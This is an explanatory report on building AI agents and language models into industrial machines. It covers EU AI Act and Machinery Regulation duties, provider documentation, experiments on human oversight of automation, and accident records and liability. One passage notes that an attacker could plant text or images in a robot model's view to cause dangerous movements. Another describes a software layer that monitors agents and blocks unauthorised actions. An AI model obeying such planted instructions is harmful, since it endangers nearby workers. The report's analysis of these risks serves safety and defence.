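A single speed limit may not be enough, because 6,000 revolutions per minute may be safe for a cutter 50 millimetres wide but could break apart a 200-millimetre cutter, whose edge would move four times as fast. The controller therefore needs a separate limit for each cutter, and must identify the cutter from a sensor or a locked setting, not from the agent. As with the gripper model, the agent may be a safety component under the AI Act if no independent limit prevents its errors from injuring someone.

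An employer that connects an AI agent to an existing machine has probably made a change that the manufacturer did not plan. If the change counts as a substantial modification, the employer takes on the manufacturer's duties. The employer may avoid those duties if fixed limits already cover everything the agent can change.

Some agents store notes about earlier jobs and use them later, so a manufacturer should not assume that an agent's behaviour is fixed just because its model's parameters are. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to let the agent store production data but not new rules for operating the machine.

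### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models bring language models even closer to controlling machines. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models treat control as predicting the next token, a small unit of data, from a mixture of images and words. A worker could write "put the cracked castings in the red bin", and the model would turn the instruction and the camera images into robot arm movements. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER and NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N1 were among the models for robots that appeared in 2025.

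In the robot cell, such a model would do the same job as the gripper model, so the same legal tests apply. But it could go wrong in many more ways. The existing gripper model may get the position of a casting wrong, while a vision-language-action model may also misinterpret the task. Perlo and colleagues warn that it could misidentify an object and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan around it. Because the model follows language, an attacker could also cause dangerous movements by placing text or images in its view.

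An operator cannot approve each movement of an arm that moves continuously, so the manufacturer needs the same conventional limits on speed, force and space as for other unproven models. The manufacturer also has to describe the machine's task, and "follow written instructions" is far too broad for a useful risk assessment. A list of permitted tasks, objects and destinations would make the robot less flexible but much easier to test.

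### What providers of general-purpose models must document

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep two sets of documents about each model, one that authorities can request and one for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

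artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the authorities' documents, including the model's design, training process, data and computing resources. European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out a shorter list for companies that build on the model. They must receive a description of its intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, inputs and outputs, along with information on the training data and on how to integrate the model.

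The metalworking company's right to this information depends on its role. If it builds its own set-point agent on the model, it is probably a provider of an AI system and can ask for the documents. If it only subscribes to a finished assistant, it is a deployer and has no such right.

Providers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", which is risk from the most capable models that could have a significant effect across the EU market, including on public health or safety. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. They must also give authorities a detailed account of their evaluations and results. These duties do not require providers to assess a model's advice on specific topics such as hydraulic seals.

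Providers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the documents for authorities and for companies that build on the models. A separate part covers systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking those risks, and give the people responsible enough resources.

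The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that following the Code does not give a presumption of conformity. A machine builder should also not treat a provider's signature on the Code as evidence that the provider's model is suitable for a machine.

### What a machine builder needs to know

A manufacturer that builds a language model into a machine must know which version it tested, how that version fails, and when the supplier will change it.

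| What the risk assessment needs | What the AI Act requires the model's provider to supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | The release date, and versions of related software where applicable | A duty to keep the version available |
| Known limits | Enough information for a good understanding of capabilities and limitations | Limits on the builder's particular task |
| Failure data | No error rates in the minimum list | Known failures and how often they occur |
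| Notice of changes | Up-to-date documentation | A warning before the model changes |

The missing version guarantee may cause the most trouble. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it without anyone touching the machine. The manufacturer's results on its 300 test questions would then provide little evidence about the new model, even if it is better on average.

The manufacturer could avoid this by running an open-source model on its own computer, where it would control every update. But Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from both sets of documents, unless the model has systemic risk, so the manufacturer might lose its right to the information it needs to assess the model.

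The provider of a general-purpose model cannot supply all the failure data a manufacturer needs, because the model's error rate depends on the task, the instructions and the documents it can consult. The provider cannot know, for example, how often the model will confuse two valves on a particular milling machine. The manufacturer has to measure that itself, but the provider could still report known weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread units in tables.

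The AI Act is somewhat unclear about how much help the provider must give the manufacturer. Article 53 requires information that helps companies comply with "this Regulation", while Recital 101 says "this or other regulations", which would include the Machinery Regulation. The recital cannot extend the article, but the manufacturer has a stronger argument under Article 53 itself, which separately requires the information to provide a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, whichever law applies to the finished product.

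If a provider refuses to supply the information listed in Annex XII, a company that builds on its model can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. This may help a company that received no documents, but it will not help one that received everything in Annex XII and still does not know how often the model fails.

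A machine builder that trains its own general-purpose model and sells it inside a machine in the EU can also have duties as a model provider under the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that not every modification creates a new model, so adapting someone else's model to a set of machine manuals does not automatically bring the same duties.

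### Article 25 and the supply chain

For high-risk AI, the Act gives companies stronger rights against their suppliers. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

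The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general-purpose assistants will have good reason to say so in their terms.

A second rule in Article 25 has no such exception. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment made clear that the rule covers open-source general-purpose models. It also added that breaching either rule can lead to fines.

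These rules would cover much of what a machine builder needs, but under the European Union's amendment, Article 25, like Article 26, does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission does not have to carry Article 25 over into the Machinery Regulation. From August 2028, a company that builds a language model into a high-risk press will therefore have to negotiate an agreement with the model's supplier, whereas a company that builds the same model into a high-risk medical device will have a legal right to one.

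Article 53 should still apply in both cases, because it regulates the model's provider, not the high-risk system. The Commission could also require machine manufacturers to document the failure modes of models they buy. But a design requirement in the Machinery Regulation would bind the manufacturer, and could leave it responsible for information its supplier refuses to provide.

The contract therefore has to fill the gap. CISA recommends asking suppliers to give details of every AI feature, including where its model runs, and to warn the customer if they discover that a feature can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The customer should be able to switch AI features off and, if possible, run them without a continuous internet connection. A machine builder should also ask for a fixed model version, notice before any change, and enough time to repeat its tests. A large carmaker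 may get all of these terms, but an integrator with 20 employees may be refused them and have to choose another supplier.

### When confirmation becomes a habit

A company can make an agent look like an adviser by requiring an operator to confirm its proposals. For example, the agent might propose a new spindle speed that takes effect only when the operator presses "confirm". Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish this arrangement from supervision, in which the system acts by itself and a person can intervene. They recommend requiring approval for decisions with serious consequences, and using supervision for predictive maintenance and steady operation.

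Approval is a safeguard only if the operator has time to check each proposal. Suppose the agent proposes a change every two minutes, and a proper check of the cutter, material and vibration takes three. In an eight-hour shift, the operator would receive 240 proposals but have time to check at most 160, and would have to decide the other 80 by guesswork or habit.

If one proposal in 200 is dangerous, about 1.2 dangerous proposals will appear per shift. An operator who catches 90% of them lets one through about every eight shifts, while one who confirms almost everything lets through about one per shift. The machine and the button are the same in both cases, so the manufacturer cannot use the button alone as evidence of safety.

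The "confirm" button also makes less difference in law than suppliers may expect. Pressing it out of habit, without checking the proposal, is foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer's risk assessment should include the case in which every proposal reaches the controller unchecked. If someone could be injured in that case, the machine needs a limit that works without the operator.

With that limit in place, the manufacturer can reduce the number of confirmations. The agent might make small changes within a tested range without approval, leaving the operator ten requests a shift to review, which would take half an hour in total. Each request should show the current value, the proposed value and an independent measurement. Confirmations that regularly take less than a second are a sign that the operator has stopped checking or that the requests did not need a person.

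When advice isn't urgent, a company can review it through its existing procedure for approving changes, as CISA suggests. A maintenance planner could review the assistant's proposals once a week, with the machine's history available. The planner would have a much better chance of finding an error than an operator who reads a message on the control panel in the middle of a job. CISA is more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before an operator notices them.

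### Limits and logs for agents

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a separate layer of software between an agent and the equipment. The layer checks whether the agent may use a particular function, compares each action with a set of rules and monitors what happens next. If something goes wrong, it can stop the action, start a recovery procedure or hand control to a person. Because the layer is separate, engineers can test and change its rules without retraining the agent.

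The researchers tested the design in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that check actions in advance did equally well. The layer made a larger difference when conditions changed during a task, reducing how often the agent continued after it became unsafe from 100% to 22.2%. It also detected 61.3% of violations during execution, while the other methods detected none.

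These results support monitoring an agent throughout its task, but they are far too weak for a safety function. Almost 4% of unauthorised actions and more than a fifth of unsafe continuations still got through, and the trials took place in simulation. A manufacturer could use such monitoring to catch mistakes early, while a conventional safety controller enforces the limits that protect people.

The agent's refusals of dangerous requests cannot replace that controller. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a test of language-model agents that plan physical tasks, in which even the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. Newer models may refuse far more, but a refusal depends on the model recognising the danger, while a speed limit in the controller applies regardless.

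The employer also needs to know what to do when the agent fails. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. The milling machine's controller could restore the last tested set-points if the agent stops responding or vibration rises above a fixed level. Operators should practise running the machine without the agent, or they may lose the skills to do so.

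Logs should show which actions the agent took. CISA advises giving the AI an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines, and recording timestamps, inputs and outputs. If the agent raises the spindle speed through the shift leader's account, an investigator may conclude that the shift leader did it. A useful entry would also include the model version, the proposed value, the person who confirmed it and the value the controller actually used. The system must save the agent's output when it is produced, because repeating the request later may produce a different answer.

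## Experiments on whether operators can oversee automated equipment

Human oversight protects workers only if someone notices that the AI is wrong and can act before anyone gets hurt. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to monitor a system and detect its anomalies. Under Section 1.1.6(e) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Researchers have tested how well people monitor automated systems, usually with simulated control rooms, robots or aircraft. Their results mostly support the Machinery Regulation's caution, but people oversee some tasks well.

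### Attention during long monitoring

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a simulated radar display for rare signals. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that detection fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that it is one of the most robust findings in psychology, but that psychologists still disagree about its cause.

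*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews two of the possible reasons why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. They may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report one. Shorter shifts and clearer displays should help with the first problem. The second also depends on how an employer treats people who raise false alarms.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The readings for speed, altitude, heading and wing flaps fluctuated constantly. Occasionally the autopilot made a real change, which lasted three seconds, and the volunteers had to judge whether it followed a rule. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each change and reacted more slowly after longer waits.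 They did not respond in about a tenth of the trials.

The factory job is probably harder than the cockpit task, because the longest wait in the experiment was only a minute and a half, while an operator at the robot cell might wait weeks for the floor camera to miss someone. However, twelve people is a very small sample, and a factory differs from a cockpit.

Even an attentive operator would be too slow to protect someone close to the arm. If an operator takes two seconds to see the danger and press the stop button, rather than the 0.2 seconds assumed earlier for the robot cell's sensors, the required distance grows from 1.35 metres to about six.

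### Wrong advice and silent faults

Automation bias occurs when people follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A factory can create the same problem, for example by letting inspectors accept the AI's verdict on a casting with one click but requiring them to fill in a form to reject it.

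Faults without visible symptoms are especially hard to catch. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines how people oversee AI agents, participants often decided whether to check further by whether the result seemed to work. They said a visible failure could "snap" them back into checking. An engineer would get no such warning from the AI-written code that unlocks a guard door too early, because it runs without error messages.

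For a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions, close to their own work, with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased, according to the team's conference summary. The Commission's account of the work concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

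Hiring is very different from machine safety, but both involve errors that are hard to see in a single case. One rejected applicant does not prove that a hiring system is biased, and one missed worker in a dark jacket does not show that the floor camera has trouble detecting people in dark jackets. An overseer who sees only individual cases may never notice such a pattern.

Other results are more encouraging for trained operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that suited their work. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

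People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Automation bias, or following wrong advice, occurred in 3.9% of the cadets' results and 9.0% of the public's, but both groups rejected correct advice more often. At the robot cell, an operator who rejects correct advice could restart the arm when the camera has rightly detected a colleague. Training that only warns people against trusting AI could make them reject correct advice more often.

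### Explanations in factory inspection

The best evidence that people can correct an industrial AI comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), workers each checked 200 product images for defects, making 9,600 judgments in all. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the AI. In half the experiment, they also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had found a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays.

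| | AI alone | People with the score | People with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory: wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiology: wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often people were right about defective items and how often they were right about faultless ones. Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, partly because they overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions. With the heatmap, workers overruled only 1.4% of correct predictions and caught nearly all the wrong ones. They took about five seconds per image either way.

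The heatmap suited this task because a worker could compare the marked spot with the picture of a faultless product. Radiologists, who had no equally simple check, were more accurate overall with the heatmap but overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Because overall accuracy can improve while oversight gets worse, a manufacturer that offers explanations as an oversight measure should report how often users catch wrong outputs.

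In *Engaging with AI* (2025), too, neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow the AI only when it was right. Showing the AI's confidence did help, but this is risky for a safety camera because a model can be confident and wrong.

### Decision support in control rooms

A process control room gives people more time than a robot cell does. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were chemical engineering students. The researchers divided them into four groups:

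1. A standard alarm system.
2. Alarms sorted by priority.
3. Sorted alarms and on-screen procedures.
4. Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI that detected faults early and suggested how to recover.

Each person handled three faults. In the two easier ones, which affected the pressure in a methanol tank, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the third group. The hardest fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The AI group acknowledged more alarms during it, but the researchers found no other significant benefit. The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate for any fault.

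The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit in the alarm flood. Sorted alarms did seem to reduce errors there, but this evidence is also weak because the researchers made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reported that AI support reduced perceived workload and improved situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The study used the same plant simulation and may have included some of the same people, so it is not clearly independent confirmation.

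Decision-support tools can also make work feel easier without improving decisions. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model chat assistant or a conventional dashboard for three tasks. The assistant reduced perceived workload and saved time on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions.

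*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that an AI inspection cell on a working assembly line cut the time per check from 82 to 61 seconds. Operators looked at the component 82% less often, and several felt less engaged. The developers interpret the drop in looks as a lighter visual workload. But if the operators must also catch the AI's mistakes, they have far fewer chances to do so.

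### Taking over when automation fails

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 204 students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the system highlighted aircraft that might collide and left the student to decide what to do. For the other half, it moved the aircraft apart itself. Both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six over three half-hour sessions.

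Students with the more automated version were slower to resolve the conflicts it missed. In both groups, students resolved fewer of them after reporting more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual. The result fits an earlier meta-analysis that the researchers cite, which found that more automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but that people lose situation awareness and take over less well when the automation fails.

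A system that misses one conflict in five is much less reliable than anything a factory should use for safety. With more reliable automation, operators would have to take over less often, but they would also be less practiced and have less reason to expect a takeover. The total risk could still fall, so the experiment is a reason not to rely on sudden takeovers, but it isn't a reason to reject automation.

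Experienced professionals can have similar problems. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that pilots who received only recommendations thought less about situations beyond the system's limits and were no faster than pilots the AI supported throughout the decision. An industrial assistant could likewise show a developing fault and the remaining options before recommending one.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure skill loss over months or years. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* draws on research into autopilots, which can lead pilots to cross-check information less often. An employer can measure the longer-term effect by timing operators in regular manual exercises and comparing the results from year to year.

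### Calling a person only when needed

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts as an alternative to constant watching. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with alerts from a trained model. The model was meant to alert them only when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and their help was likely to be useful.

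| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of eight useful alerts and nine useless ones for the fixed rules, and seven useful and four useless for the model. This trade-off is good for a robot that gets stuck, because a missed alert only causes a delay.

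The same trade-off would be unacceptable when people are in danger. Withholding an alert because a model predicts no useful help is a safety decision. At the robot cell, a learned model could decide when to call someone to clear a jam, but fixed rules should trigger every alarm about a blocked camera lens or a failed stop. In the experiment, recovery after an alert took 11 to 14 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a jam but far too slow to protect someone in the arm's path.

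In a simulation with 27 participants, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found that novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. The study had only five experienced operators, but if the pattern holds, waiting could be dangerous when the problem involves a person. A written rule for when to stop the machine is safer than relying on each operator's judgment.

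### A design that satisfies both laws

The two legal texts conflict only if oversight means watching the machine continuously. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for monitoring by alarms, tests and records. The Commission will have to deal with the tension directly when it adds requirements that reflect Article 14 to the annex that already contains section 1.1.6(e). Until then, a manufacturer can assign each task according to the time available:

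| Time before harm | Example | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a few seconds | Someone walks towards the arm | An automatic safety function |
| No immediate harm, because the machine has stopped | Coolant covers the camera lens | An alarm calls a named technician |
| Several minutes | A reactor slowly overheats | An operator with prioritised alarms, and an automatic shutdown if the operator fails |
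| Days or weeks | The camera misses more people in winter clothing | A technician who tests the camera and reviews its records |

This resembles what Sharma and Pursiainen call "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set the safety limits and the thresholds at which the AI calls in a person, while the AI works within those limits. They recommend this approach mainly for crises, but it also suits a factory. They accept full automation where people are too slow to act, provided that the system's design ensures safety.

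The alarm should come after the machine has reached a safe state, so that a slow response delays production rather than injuring someone. Where stopping is dangerous, as in some chemical processes, the designer needs to measure how long operators take to diagnose and correct the fault. Those tests should include tired operators and several alarms at once, because average times measured in quiet conditions would be too optimistic.

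*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring and intervention as separate processes. Overseers collect evidence until they have enough to intervene, and the perceived costs of errors and interventions influence how they interpret it. A simple calculation shows why authority to stop the line matters. If *p* is the probability of danger, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* × cost of an injury > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless stop

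If a company considers an injury 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, an operator should stop the line whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. If fear of a reprimand makes a needless stop feel one-tenth as bad as an injury, the same operator will wait until the probability exceeds about 9%. A promise not to penalise stops therefore changes when operators act, even if they see the same screen. The employer also has to honour that promise when a stop delays an urgent order.

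The law protects workers who respond to serious and imminent danger, but a company's own rule should also cover honest mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists the working environment among the factors that make an overseer effective, along with the system's design and the person's own characteristics. For example, if a supervisor praises the fastest shift every Friday, workers may hesitate to press even a well-designed stop button.

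The employer should then test the whole arrangement with people. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, argues for making such tests compulsory, after an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice. A factory could trigger 60 realistic test alarms over a year, at unannounced times, with the machine in a safe state. Even if the staff handle all 60 correctly, their true failure rate could be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. That result would be useful evidence for relying on staff as a second line of defence, but far too weak to justify using them in place of an automatic safety function.

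### Oversight away from the machine

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. The results of the Siemens workers who saw only a score support this view, but most of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI.

These experiments mostly test someone who judges one output at a time, but overseers also commission equipment, test it periodically and review its logs. None of this work depends on a fast reaction. If a camera fails to detect someone during test entries into a cell before the first shift, a technician can keep the cell out of service while the integrator fixes the problem.

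Log review can also reveal faults that an operator would miss in real time. If 200 people a day enter the camera's area and the camera misses one in 1,000, it will miss someone about once every five days. With a scanner that helps find possible misses, as on the forklift, a technician can check the week's images in one session. At the five seconds per image that the Siemens workers needed, checking 200 saved images would take about 17 minutes.

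This is still a search for rare events, so the technician's attention may decline. The employer can keep sessions short and mix in a few images of known misses to check how many the technician finds. The technician should also compare results by clothing, posture, lighting and software version, because a pattern may be obvious across 50 cases even when each case seems due to chance.

Amazu and colleagues note that process plants log operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. A factory that reviewed these records could learn which alarms operators ignore, which faults they correct by hand and whether they are taking longer to respond.

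Log review cannot protect the first person the camera misses, so the cell still needs automatic protection. The review also works only if the employer keeps the logs and lets the reviewer take the camera out of service.

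## After an accident: records, disclosure and liability

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He was in his 40s and worked for a robot installation company, which had sent him to check the machine's sensor before a test run. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. Its arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

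In the first reports, the South Korean news agency Yonhap cited police as saying that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box (*S. Korean man killed by industrial robot*, The Malaysian Insight, 2023). A day later, police gave the Associated Press a different account (*An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, 2023). The head of investigations at the local station said the machine did not use advanced AI and simply moved boxes. Another officer, who spoke anonymously, denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. The officer said that the robot's sensors identify boxes and that security video showed the man near it holding a box, which had probably triggered the arm.

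According to the police, the sensor correctly detected a box. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) took the officer's remarks to mean that the robot could not distinguish the man from a box. The two accounts are compatible, because a machine that looks only for boxes cannot detect the person carrying one. A safeguard that kept the arm still while the man was within reach would have saved him, but a better box detector would not have.

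Police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, but they were still investigating possible defects with other agencies. The two explanations overlap, because if a technician can set off the arm by carrying a box past it, a designer should have foreseen that someone would. The plant's owner called for safer ways to test and introduce robots.

### The lawsuit against Tesla and FANUC

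Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and the Japanese robot maker FANUC over an accident at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, on 22 July 2023. Rohrlich (2025) reports in *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* that Hinterdobler was helping an engineer dismantle a robot from the Model 3 production line. When the engineer tried to remove a motor at the robot's base, the arm allegedly swung free, driven by its own power and a counterweight of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes), and threw Hinterdobler to the floor, knocking him unconscious. He is seeking $51 million, including $7 million for past and future medical costs.

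He accuses Tesla of failing to ensure the robot was unpowered, secured and stable before the work began. He accuses FANUC of negligent design and poor instructions. Neither company had formally answered the allegations by 22 September 2025, but Tesla's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Manufacturing Dive. They argued that California's workers' compensation law prevents him from suing his employer.

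None of the allegations in these reports concerns AI. A counterweight stores energy whatever the software does, so someone has to secure it before anyone removes the parts that hold it.

Hinterdobler also alleges that Tesla has video of the accident and has repeatedly refused to show it to him. In Goseong, police could describe the security video within two days. Even when a recording exists, access to it may depend on who asks.

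### What accident statistics leave out

Manufacturing Dive reports that researchers found 77 robot-related accidents, with 93 injuries, in data for 2015 to 2022 from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The injuries included finger amputations and fractures of the head, torso, legs and feet.

This works out at about ten accidents a year for the whole country. The count can include only accidents that reached the agency's records, and it doesn't measure risk, which would require the number of hours people spent near robots. Rohrlich cites a 2024 study that found robot injuries and deaths have risen steadily as robots have become more common, which could happen even if each robot had become safer.

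Such small numbers would also make the effect of AI hard to detect. If AI contributes to an average of one of these ten accidents a year, about one year in four will have two or more such accidents by chance, even if the underlying risk stays the same. A rise from one to two would therefore be weak evidence of a real change.

The European Commission's study of machinery accidents has more data, but the data are less consistent. Its contractor, CSIL, is combining member states' figures with European statistics on accidents, production and employment, and with interviews and questionnaires. According to the Commission's draft minutes for April 2026, the national data were inconsistent, often lacked detail and came from different reporting methods. CSIL tried to harmonise them and fill the gaps from other sources. It could not use the European Injury Database, which would have added accidents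 outside work, because the data structures were incompatible.

At the meeting, member states and other participants stressed the need to establish the root cause of each accident, and in particular whether the machine was at fault. This is essential if accident figures are to help decide which machines need a notified body, because a count of press injuries does not show how many a better press would have prevented.

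Neither the American count nor the Commission's study, as the minutes describe it, isolates accidents involving AI. One reason is that an investigator usually can't tell from the outside whether a machine uses a trained model. The Goseong reports show how easily a database could misclassify an accident. Someone who classified the death from the first report would have recorded a perception failure, while someone who used the police account a day later would not. To distinguish such cases, an accident form would have to record whether a trained model influenced the machine's movements or safeguards, and what the model's output was just before the injury. Most employers could provide that output only if the machine had logged it.

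### A similar accident in the EU in 2028

Suppose a similar accident happens at a packing plant in the EU on 7 November 2028. This robot cell does contain AI, because a trained camera model finds the boxes and is also supposed to stop the arm when it detects a person. The integrator sold the cell in March 2027 and last updated its safety software in June 2028. A technician from an outside maintenance firm walks up carrying a box, and the arm pins him to the conveyor. He survives with serious injuries.

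An investigator has to find out why the arm did not stop. The camera may have missed the man, detected him too late, or detected him in time, but the controller or the brakes failed. Several companies hold parts of the evidence. The table assumes that they keep records only as long as EU law requires.

| Record | Likely holder | Earliest lawful deletion | Access without a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
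| Technical file | Integrator | March 2037 | Market surveillance authorities |
| Log of safety-software versions | Integrator | June 2033 | An authority that gives reasons |
| The camera's safety-related decisions | Packing plant | 7 November 2029 if the model is "self-evolving"; otherwise there may be no record | An authority that gives reasons |
| Evidence of changes to the software | Packing plant, in the machine | No period in the Machinery Regulation | No right or restriction in the Regulation |
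| Risk assessments | Each employer, for its own workers | Depends on national law | Safety representatives and authorities |
| Security video | Packing plant | No minimum in machinery law | People who appear in it, under data protection law |

The technician's safety representatives can see the maintenance firm's risk assessment, but the EU's Framework Directive does not give them the same right to see the packing plant's. The representatives can complain to the labour inspectorate, and the market surveillance authority can demand the machine's logs from the companies. National law determines whether the technician can see what the authority collected.

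He can ask the plant for a copy of the security footage of himself, because EU data protection law gives people access to their personal data. He should ask quickly, since the plant may overwrite the video within days. Machinery law does not require the plant to keep the footage, and the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not cover this cell.

If the model did not keep learning in the plant, an expert could run the camera's original images through the same version of the model and check whether it misses the man again. Security footage from another angle is a poor substitute for those images. If the model did keep learning, the expert would also need a copy of its parameters from the moment of the accident, and further learning may already have overwritten them.

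### Getting the records through a compensation claim

A lawsuit gives the technician stronger rights. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the old directive covers earlier products. The new directive's original start date was a day later, which would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither law, but a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

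Under Article 9, a claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads a document, but confidentiality does not automatically defeat the request. The technician could therefore obtain parts of the technical file, such as the camera's test results, that the packing plant had no right to see when it bought the cell.

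Article 9 has no exception for records that a company made for another purpose. The integrator might object that the Machinery Regulation requires some logs "exclusively" to show an authority that a product conforms, but this objection is weak because the word describes why the manufacturer must keep the logs. Still, neither law addresses how the two interact on this point, so a court may have to settle it.

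A more serious limitation is that Article 9 binds only the parties to the case. If the technician sues the integrator, the packing plant is not a defendant, even though it probably holds the camera's decision log. The technician would have to rely on national rules for obtaining evidence from third parties. But if the integrator can download the log remotely, the technician could argue that the log is also at the integrator's disposal.

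The technician has three years to start proceedings, counted from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company liable for it. But the record of the camera's decisions may lawfully be deleted after one year, which benefits anyone who wants it gone. Article 9 applies only once a case is before a court, and national law governs any earlier disclosure. His lawyer should therefore write to all the companies within days of the accident and ask them to preserve the logs, the video and the model.

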